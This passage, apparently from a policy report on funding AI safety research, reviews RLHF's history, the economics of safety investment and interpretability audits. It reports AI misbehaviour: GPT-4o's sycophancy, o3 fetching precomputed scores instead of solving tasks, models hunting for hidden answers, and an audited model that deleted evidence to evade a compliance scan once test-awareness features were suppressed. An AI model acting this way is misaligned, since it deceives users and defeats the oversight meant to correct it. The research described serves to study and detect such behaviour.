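However, slack makes AI less useful for some tasks. Jackson acknowledges that some of the most valuable uses, such as running an industrial process faster than people could, depend on speed and close connection. If a company has to wait for a person to approve every step, it loses much of what it paid for. Research could earn its return by making agents dependable enough to work quickly without the same risk.

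Some of the precautions also depend on unfinished research. A data centre may run AI systems for many customers at once, and its operator may struggle to tell which system is causing harm. Switching off the whole data centre would stop the harm but also cut off the other customers. RAND's crisis exercises exposed this gap, and Jackson warns that unprepared responders may be unable to work out what to shut down before the damage is done. Tools to spot abnormal behaviour and trace it to a particular system would help.

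### What happens when rivals copy the results?

If American researchers published a better way to detect failing AI agents, Chinese companies might adopt it the following month. This would not weaken the break-even case for the programme, because the United States would still avoid its own accidents. It might even strengthen the case, since foreign agents that fail less often will do less damage to American customers and suppliers.

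Copying is a serious problem for a country that wants to be ahead. The runner-up in Jackson's example never catches up if both countries cut their accident costs by the same amount. Jackson lists learning from others' mistakes as one advantage of adopting AI late, and a rival could learn from American research as readily as from American accidents.

Careful deployment is harder for a rival to copy than a published paper, because it depends on things like power company staff who know how to run the grid by hand. If Jackson is right that resilience can give a country a lasting edge, most of that edge probably comes from such habits and equipment. Research would then make the country richer and safer without doing much to improve its position relative to rivals.

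Jackson also found that the main American, Chinese and European AI strategies rarely treat managing AI risk as a source of national advantage. The closest American example was the Action Plan's aim to lead in testing advanced models for national security risks. So his argument describes what governments could gain but does not yet explain what they fund.

### Would companies pay anyway?

In a survey that Jackson cites, the consultancy Deloitte found that only one in five companies using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Companies might be neglecting safety, or agents might be so new that most companies haven't developed such a system yet.

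Jackson gives a stronger reason to expect too little spending. A company whose agent fails may pass much of the damage to others. Suppose a fault will cost a supplier $2 million and its customers $8 million, and a fix costs $4 million. The supplier won't buy the fix, even though it would prevent $10 million in total losses. The customers may also spend too little, because protecting their own systems does little good if a careless supplier can still cause them to fail. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, researchers described the same problem among firms deciding whether to protect shared infrastructure.

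But this is a reason to make the supplier pay for the damage, which a government can do without funding research. The supplier would buy the fix if a court made it compensate its customers or an insurer charged it for the risk. The case for public research money is stronger when the fix doesn't exist yet and a company that invented it couldn't stop competitors from using it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the market won't close the funding gap by itself and that philanthropy is too small to do so. It points to the National Institutes of Health, whose spending on biomedical research led to more patents without displacing private investment. This is evidence that public money can increase total research spending. AI may be different, though, because the companies that sell the most advanced models also do much of the research on their safety. Brookings'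 *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) includes a warning that untrustworthy models scare customers away. To the extent that this is true, companies already have a reason to fund safety research.

The US private sector certainly has the money for a large research programme. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A $10 billion programme spread over five years would raise that federal figure by about 60 percent, but would cost less per year than 2 percent of the private total. In 2021 a national commission recommended $16 billion for the 2025 fiscal year to keep American leadership in AI, and the government spent about a fifth of that. An appeal to national advantage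 evidently doesn't guarantee funding, even when an official commission makes it.

### Which research comes out ahead

These calculations favour research that would soon prevent expensive failures in systems Americans already use. Examples include tests that predict how an agent will behave at work, monitors that catch it misbehaving, and tools that trace an accident to its cause. In one proposal of this kind, the New Lines Institute (2026) calls for $1.5 billion over five years for safety-critical neuro-symbolic research, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic. Its reason is that the most versatile machine learning isn't reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. An explicit rule could stop a medical system from exceeding a maximum dose, but it would help much less with a general-purpose agent whose task nobody can reduce to rules.

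A hundred accidents that cost $10 million each do less damage than one failure like CrowdStrike's, so a state that counts its losses properly should care most about faults that could affect many organisations at once, such as a flaw in a model that thousands of companies use. Misalignment could be such a flaw, because every copy of the model might pursue the same wrong goal. Even a government interested only in American losses therefore has some reason to study misalignment in current models.

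Basic research may also return more than a simple calculation based on accidents suggests. In *The Composition of Federal R&D Spending and U.S. Productivity Growth*, Sytsma and Scott (2026) found that increases in federal spending on basic research brought the greatest productivity returns, mainly by letting the economy produce more from the same labour and capital. That result covers federal research in general, so it can't show that a particular study of neural networks will bring a return. But it gives a finance ministry a reason not to spend the whole budget on products nearly ready to use.

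Superhuman alignment remains the hardest work to justify this way. If its main benefit is to prevent a catastrophe, it has almost no value in a calculation that leaves catastrophe out. It would pass a ten-year test only if officials expected both that AI systems people can't check would start causing expensive accidents within those ten years and that the research would be ready in time.

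## Training on human feedback: an alignment method that became a product

One piece of alignment research became a commercial product in about five years. In 2017, researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They made an older idea practical, and it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By the end of 2022, OpenAI had used it to build ChatGPT. People who worry about AI catastrophe still disagree about whether RLHF made one less likely.

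### How people's choices become a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a score, called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well for chess, where a program can tell who won, but badly for cleaning a table, because any formula for a clean table will probably have loopholes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had the system learn the reward from people instead. They asked people only which of two attempts was better, because people often find that easier than scoring each attempt consistently.

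With a language model, a person starts by comparing two answers to the same prompt. Researchers then train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict such choices. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a number, r(x, y). If the rater preferred answer a to answer b, training adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time. The loss is small if the preferred answer scored much higher and large if the reward model ranked the two answers in the wrong order. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

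The reward model can now score any number of answers without a person reading them. The language model writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But the reward model is only an estimate, and it is least trustworthy on answers unlike those that people compared. A language model under enough pressure may drift towards nonsense that happens to score well. To discourage this, researchers subtract a penalty and train the model to maximise

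r(x, y) − λ log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original model and the new model give this answer. If the new model is ten times as likely as the original to give it, the penalty is 2.3λ. A larger λ keeps the new model closer to the original and reduces the score's influence.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. In one, a person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot had learned to do one backflip after another. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a formula for backflips, and the robot they trained with it did them less elegantly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presents the work as a step towards safe AI, on the grounds that a slightly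 wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour.

The method's weaknesses also appeared early. When the researchers collected every comparison at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies never ended. The robot arm that only seemed to grip its object also came from this project. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image, which helped the raters judge depth.

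OpenAI then moved from games to text. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, it hired a small group of contractors for a project on summaries, instead of using anonymous workers from an online marketplace, because it wanted better comparisons. OpenAI moved towards a general product in March 2022 with InstructGPT, a retrained version of its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, not to do what a user asks. Given a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories.

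*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the retraining. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking is efficient because one ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. It then used 31,000 prompts to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how the language model answered before this step.

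Raters preferred answers from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data gave similar ratings, so the preference for InstructGPT was not limited to the people whose feedback trained it.

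The retraining also took far less computing than training GPT-3. Engineers measure computing work in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. Training it to imitate the contractors took 4.9, and training the full 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 60, or 1.6 percent of the GPT-3 figure. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at the time, spending more on alignment would help OpenAI's customers more than training larger models.

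OpenAI's safety results were mixed. When OpenAI told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no better, and when asked for toxic text it was much worse. OpenAI had made the model more obedient, which makes it safer only if its users want something safe. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished model. They agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so the model had no single set of human preferences to learn.

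In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone use a similarly trained model through a chat window. Later versions learned from several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

### Did the research make AI safer?

ChatGPT's success led some safety researchers to wonder whether developing RLHF had been a mistake. Paul Christiano, who had helped to create the method and later led the OpenAI team working on it, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023) as groundwork for more ambitious alignment methods. He pointed out that those methods also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought this impractical, so somebody had to show that it worked. He also expected researchers to learn more about how models mislead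 their overseers by training real models to satisfy overseers than by reasoning about hypothetical ones.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He believed a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have done nearly as well.

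In 73 percent of comparisons, raters preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size that had only imitated the contractors. That is a bigger difference than "nearly as well" suggests, though more or better examples to imitate might have narrowed it. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies, as an example of what companies would have sold without RLHF. But he relied on another forum user's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

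Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than they first seemed to. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano accepted. Christiano then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. These are guesses about the effect of the whole release, of which RLHF was one part.

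Much of the dispute depends on whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought so, and named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and that among other labs pushing for more capable AI, only Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had set up RLHF. If Christiano is right, safety researchers did little to speed up commercial AI, but they also deserve less credit for the method's benefits.

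Christiano conceded part of this criticism. He had hoped to move quickly from RLHF to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. These methods turned out to need models roughly 100 times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else until companies developed RLHF. He considered this the best argument against the work's impact.

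Critics also said that RLHF would hide problems, because it removes behaviour that looks bad to a rater and leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes. Later experiments support the critics' worry. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that when Anthropic used RLHF on a model that had learned to cheat, the model stopped behaving badly in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. In another Anthropic experiment, a model trained on tasks it could cheat at seemed aligned in tests without a clear grader (Qi, Wright et al., 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). But researchers discovered these problems by training real models and studying them, as Christiano had recommended.

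### When people like the wrong answer

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the users'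 ratings over the testers' doubts.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to delay them. So a company can have good reason to correct flattery once it becomes embarrassing. But a smaller increase in flattery that users enjoyed and nobody complained about would have looked like an improvement on the same measures.

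Sharma and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn a slight bias of this kind among raters into a strong one in the model.

Suppose a user states something false, and raters choose an answer that agrees over one that corrects it 60 percent of the time. These figures are invented. The reward model learns to score the agreeing answer about 0.4 higher. The best trade-off between score and penalty then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.4/λ). If the original model agreed with 30 percent of such claims, the new one behaves as follows:

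| Strength of the penalty (λ) | How often the new model agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 1/3 | 59% |
| 1/10 | 96% |

The raters favored agreement 60 to 40, but with a weak penalty the model agrees nearly every time. If most raters had favored correction, the same training would have made the model correct people more often.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view to each, and scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they generated many answers and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. They propose subtracting points for agreeing with a false claim, and prove that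 this is the smallest change that stops training from making sycophancy worse. They have not tested the fix in a full training run, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express indirectly.

Companies can avoid raters' biases by using automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. But a model can exploit those too, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, when told to write a fast program, instead fetched the answer the scoring software had already computed. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. More instruction would not have helped much, since o3 could already describe what the user wanted.

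The problem persisted in 2026, though it varied widely between models. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero for two of Anthropic's Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model. In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) gave models difficult coding problems after removing every copy of the answer from the test environment. Nearly all the models still searched for one, mostly on the hardest problems. Rogero finds the evidence mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

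Developers have a commercial reason to stop this kind of cheating, but METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may backfire, because training then also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and then closing them, which is harder. A company that cares only about complaints could be satisfied with either remedy, because both make visible cheating rarer.

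### What could a government have added?

Private organisations paid for nearly all of this research. Christiano and colleagues thank OpenAI and DeepMind for their support and mention no government grant. The early experiments were cheap, with a single Atari run costing about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. OpenAI was still a non-profit in 2017, so part of the money came from donors who cared about safety rather than investors expecting a return.

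By 2022 a subsidy would have had almost no additionality, because the retraining was cheap and gave OpenAI a better product to sell.

A grant might have made more difference before 2017, when most researchers doubted that the method was practical, but an official would have had to back it against most expert opinion. An earlier success would also have brought forward the commercial boom that Habryka regretted. A finance ministry would see $10 billion of extra domestic AI investment as a national benefit, but Habryka thought it harmed the whole world by leaving less time to prepare for dangerous systems. If he is right, RLHF had a large national benefit but perhaps harmed the world overall, and a state that considered only the national benefit would still have funded it.

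Government money can add more where commercial feedback is poor. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's research funder, helped pay for the study by Shapira and colleagues, along with two private foundations. By then sycophancy had already embarrassed OpenAI, which had its own reasons to work on it, so the grants don't prove that the research depended on public money. But the study gives every developer a way to check whether a reward model favours agreement, while a company can fix its own model without explaining the cause to anyone else.

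The largest gap in training on human feedback is work that raters can't judge and for which nobody has a simple aid. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work on current models did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, and OpenAI could sell InstructGPT without solving those problems.

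## Do business customers pay for safer models?

A travel agency can save on staff by letting a chatbot answer its customers. But if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason to pay for a safer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses this example to ask how much safety such businesses would buy, and whether the AI company supplying them would provide enough.

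### One AI company and five travel agencies

In Tsoy's model, one AI company, the provider, supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, does extra safety training on its own data if that is profitable, and decides how much to sell. Only the firms lose money when the language model makes a mistake, so the provider gains from safety only through the higher fees it can negotiate for a safer model.

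A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the number of safety-training examples the provider collects and k is the number the firm adds. With perfect training the cost would be a. The rest is the cost of imperfect training, which shrinks as examples accumulate, and β sets how fast. The provider's examples are less relevant to any one firm, which is why ρ is below 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help a travel agency as much as 100 of its own, but they help every other agency too.

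An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking bookings from other agencies. Some of its extra profit therefore comes at its rivals' expense, but it ignores their losses when deciding how much to spend on safety. Every agency does this, so together they spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. With five agencies, β equal to 1, and moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for about 53 percent more safety training than if they all chose together.

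That is too much only from the owners' point of view. Lower costs also lower prices, and if travellers' gains from lower prices are included, the same five agencies do about 3 percent too little. Neither figure includes the harm that mistakes do to travellers. Adding competitors doesn't necessarily help, because each agency then has a smaller business to protect and less reason to spend on it.

A provider may not invest in safety training even when the training is worth more to its customers than it costs. Suppose the provider could spend $3 million on training that would raise the profits of five client agencies by $1 million each. It has to spend the money before it bargains over fees. If it then gets half of each agency's gain, it receives $2.5 million and loses $500,000. The agencies would gain by paying the provider more, but each bargains separately and would rather let the others pay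 the extra.

This shortfall can be large. The provider does only about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit if the two sides bargain as equals, ρ is 0.5, customers pay a flat subscription, and the agencies do some training of their own. The provider does even less training if it charges by use, because it then collects less.

Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider's safety training and recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit. It could also set a minimum level of safety, though too strict a minimum might drive the provider out of the market. Both measures mainly split the cost of safety among businesses that all benefit, so neither needs a research programme. The model covers only everyday errors that more training predictably reduces, and excludes catastrophic risks. It also has a single provider, whereas real AI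 companies compete for customers.

### What buyers ask for

In *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, the analyst firm Futurum Group gives its opinion that business buyers want more than hype from AI companies. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and its customers is better evidence of what buyers want, because both sides had something to lose.

When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it began storing all prompts and answers for 30 days. The new policy overrode earlier agreements to store nothing, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic wanted to use the records to catch misuse. A hacker can split an attack into many harmless-looking requests and send them from several accounts, so software that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern.

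Many banks, hospitals and law firms have rules about who may see their information, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) acknowledges that many customers found the models difficult to use under the new policy. OpenAI saw a chance to win business and in August began testing a system to detect misuse across related conversations without keeping business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

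Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own solution, developed with more than 100 customers. Companies would store the records in their own cloud accounts, Anthropic's software would scan them for signs of serious misuse, and any warnings would go to the customer's staff. By 23 November, business customers could keep their prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

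This is fairly good evidence that confidentiality attracts business customers. One customer Anthropic quotes can now use AI in parts of its business where it couldn't before. Anthropic chose the quotations, but it is unlikely to have redesigned its monitoring unless the old policy was losing it business.

The evidence that customers will pay to protect other people is much weaker. Anthropic charges nothing for the new system, so customers pay only their cloud provider's storage bill. Part of the monitoring also protects the customer, such as by detecting stolen passwords. And Anthropic put confidentiality ahead of monitoring for a few months by letting eligible customers go back to storing nothing until the system was ready, although it had argued that effective detection requires stored data.

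The new arrangement also works better against some threats than others. A bank's security team will want to know if a thief is using the bank's account, but warning a company may achieve little if the company itself is using the model for an attack.

### Safety in Anthropic's accounts

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which required it to tell investors about risks to its business. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as part of the company's identity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that AI companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety.

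The warnings to investors present safety more as an expense. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against model theft. Anthropic also cautioned that safety measures might let competitors improve faster. Preventing theft is partly ordinary self-interest, since the model is what Anthropic sells, but a stolen model could also hurt people who aren't its customers.

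Enforcing its usage policies and commercial terms could cost Anthropic revenue. Customers it had flagged for breaking them brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). A similar share of its third-quarter 2026 revenue, which was about $17 billion, would be roughly $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion. Some of those customers may have broken only commercial terms unrelated to safety, so this is an upper limit on what enforcing the safety rules alone would cost.

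Anthropic also warned that its views on safety could provoke a "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It added that its dispute with the Pentagon might put off other customers.

A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, so the filing probably makes safety look worse for business than it is. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic played down how much it would give up for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company.

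You can't tell from one company's total revenue whether a good safety record attracts customers, because too many other things affect it at the same time. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent between the second and third quarters, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz lists the data-storage rule among the causes, along with several unpopular models, a strong new competitor from OpenAI and perhaps a summer lull. Anthropic disclosed in the same quarter that Claude models had broken into real computer systems, and most customers evidently stayed. Anthropic could learn more by comparing how quickly banks and less regulated firms adopted Fable 5 before and after it relaxed the rule.

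### Harm to people who aren't customers

If a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose, the hospital may face a lawsuit, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. It gains almost nothing by paying for a model that refuses to help a stranger design a virus, because the refusal protects the hospital's staff and patients just as well if another hospital pays for it.

Such a safeguard can even make the product worse for an honest buyer. Anthropic may pass questions about biology, chemistry or hacking from Fable 5 to an older model, which it said happens in under 5 percent of sessions. A drug company could have its questions rerouted fairly often, which would give it a reason to prefer a supplier with looser rules, unless that supplier's models were worse in other ways.

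*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt outsiders. Customers who get hurt can buy elsewhere, which gives the company a reason to be careful even without a lawsuit. Outsiders, such as detectives who have to follow up a false tip from a model, have no purchases to withdraw. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) mentions that police officials in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had submitted such a tip in a murder investigation.

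Bad publicity gives companies some reason to protect outsiders. But after a very serious accident, the public might turn against AI companies in general, including the careful ones. A company that prevented the accident would pay the whole cost of doing so, while its competitors would also avoid the backlash.

Competitors also benefit from exploratory research. Suppose a company could spend $100 million looking for a way to detect hidden goals in a model. Success would save the company $80 million and its competitors $200 million, because they could read the paper or hire the people who wrote it. Even if the company were certain of success, it wouldn't start, because it would lose $20 million. Keeping the method secret would stop competitors from benefiting, but the company would still gain only $80 million unless customers would pay extra for a method only it had.

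Uncertain results also make safety research harder to sell. In Tsoy's model, a business that buys more training examples knows roughly how many mistakes they will prevent. Nobody can make a similar estimate for research that may take five years and find nothing. InstructGPT was easier to sell because customers could see the improvement at once.

### Making companies pay for the harm

Courts can give companies a reason to protect outsiders by holding the companies liable for damage. In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents lead firms or their provider to do more safety training. The results are similar in a version of the model where the provider is liable.

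However, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, and a $2 billion precaution would prevent it. The precaution prevents $10 billion of damage on average, so the company should buy it. But if the company could pay at most $150 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution saves it only $1.5 billion on average, so it won't buy it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The $150 billion limit is realistic for one of the richest AI companies, since Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, according to Mowshowitz.

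Insurance could close some of this gap. If the company had to buy insurance for the full $1 trillion, the insurer would charge at least $10 billion without the precaution and might charge almost nothing with it, so the company would take the precaution. Insurers can also inspect their customers, refuse to cover reckless ones and pay for safety research. But insurance can make people careless, because someone else will pay for the damage. Insurers sometimes charge too little in order to win business, or ask only for paperwork.

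A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy such insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore proposes that governments require it for catastrophic risks and try to bring about one specialised insurer for the main AI developers, ideally one they own jointly. This would stop a developer from in effect insuring itself through its own insurance company. A shared insurer should also be more willing to fund exploratory research, because it would save on claims whichever developer used the results. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that insures AI, although that company did not fund the work.

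The largest risks may still be too big to insure. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If an accident killed most people, few victims would be alive to sue, and there would probably be no insurer to pay them.

Outside audits would help customers and insurers check whether a model is as safe as its maker claims. Companies have started to pay for them. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*. But audits are useful only if their tests work, and Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at concealing their objectives. Insurers can't offer a discount for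 removing hidden goals unless they can tell whether a model has them.

### What is left for the state

A government would probably waste money by funding work that lets a bank trust its own AI agents, because banks will pay for that work and AI companies are already competing to supply it. If an AI company does too little training because it can't charge its customers enough for it, a tax or a safety standard is a more direct remedy than a research grant.

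Public money is better spent on preventing harm to citizens who aren't customers. This harm is a national loss, so a government has a selfish reason to prevent it, but much of it doesn't appear in any company's accounts. The government should let courts and insurers deal with harm they can trace and price, and fund research that makes more of it traceable. For example, it could fund methods for working out which company's agent caused an accident, or tests for concealed goals that any auditor could use. Companies would do some of this research anyway, but they have little reason to build tools that would help victims sue them.

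Research on superhuman alignment would need public money even if the courts worked perfectly, because the worst accidents are beyond what any company or insurer could pay for. The government can't expect customers to fund much of it either, because they can't check a superhuman model's work and so can't tell whether it has the goals its maker intended.

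## Interpretability: one line of research with several buyers

Interpretability research tries to let people judge a model by what happens inside it, which may still be possible when they can't judge it by its work. Armies, companies and alignment researchers all want it to succeed, so it is a good test of whether research funded for present needs also helps align superhuman AI.

Suppose an army uses a model to plan supply runs, and the model chooses an unusually long route. The officer in charge wants an explanation before the trucks leave. The company that sold the model wants to find any fault, such as the model having learned to avoid bridges from records of a year with heavy floods. An alignment researcher wants to know whether the model has a hidden objective, such as getting high scores from whoever reviews its plans.

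The company can check its answer by correcting the fault and seeing which road the model then picks. The officer has no time for that test, so the explanation has to be true of this decision and not just plausible. The researcher has the hardest job because nobody can tell her what the hidden objective would look like, and finding nothing is reassuring only if her tools would have detected such an objective had it existed.

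### How researchers find a feature and change it

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. In Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, each list has 2,304 numbers. A single number is rarely interpretable by itself because it helps represent many concepts. Researchers therefore look for combinations of numbers, or directions, that each correspond to one concept, and they call these directions features.

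The most studied tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to copy the activations. It rewrites each activation x as a sum

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature's direction and each z is its strength. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first part penalises an inaccurate copy. The second penalises using many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given piece of text.

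An invented model with only two numbers per activation shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose "French" is the direction (1, 0), "legal" is (0, 1) and "this is a test" is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is then either 3 parts French plus 4 parts legal, or 5 parts test. Both combinations reproduce the activation exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so the autoencoder uses the "this is a test" direction, even though the model may have been processing a French contract.

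Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest and the words it makes more likely. Often they have another language model write the label. They can then change the behaviour of the model they are studying by subtracting a multiple of the feature from its activations while it runs. Subtracting too little has no effect, and subtracting too much makes the model produce nonsense.

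Two simpler methods don't need an autoencoder. Researchers can give the model a pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtract one activation from the other to get a direction. Or they can use labelled examples to train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that is high when a concept is present.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

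Anthropic used several of these methods before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model's *System Card* (2025) describes the work as the first audit of a leading model's internals before release, as far as the company knows. The researchers trained an autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On prompts designed to tempt the model into misconduct, features for fake or fictional content were among those that had strengthened most.

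The researchers then chose 14 directions that seemed related to being tested, ten from the autoencoder and four from pairs of prompts. They suppressed these one at a time and reran the tests. In one scenario, the model found company emails showing that a compliance scan was about to expose its misconduct, and that a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without the deletion being logged. The unaltered model refused. With one of the directions suppressed, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

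| Test | How often the unaltered model mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Suppressing ten random features equally strongly produced no misaligned actions on the first test, so the effect wasn't just damage to the model. But the 8–9 percent result came from the most effective of the 14 directions, and most produced between 0 and 5 percent. The altered model also deleted the files without its usual reasoning, so the change may have impaired its judgement as well as its recognition of the test. When the researchers measured four of the features in an unaltered earlier version of the model, those features weakly predicted its misconduct.

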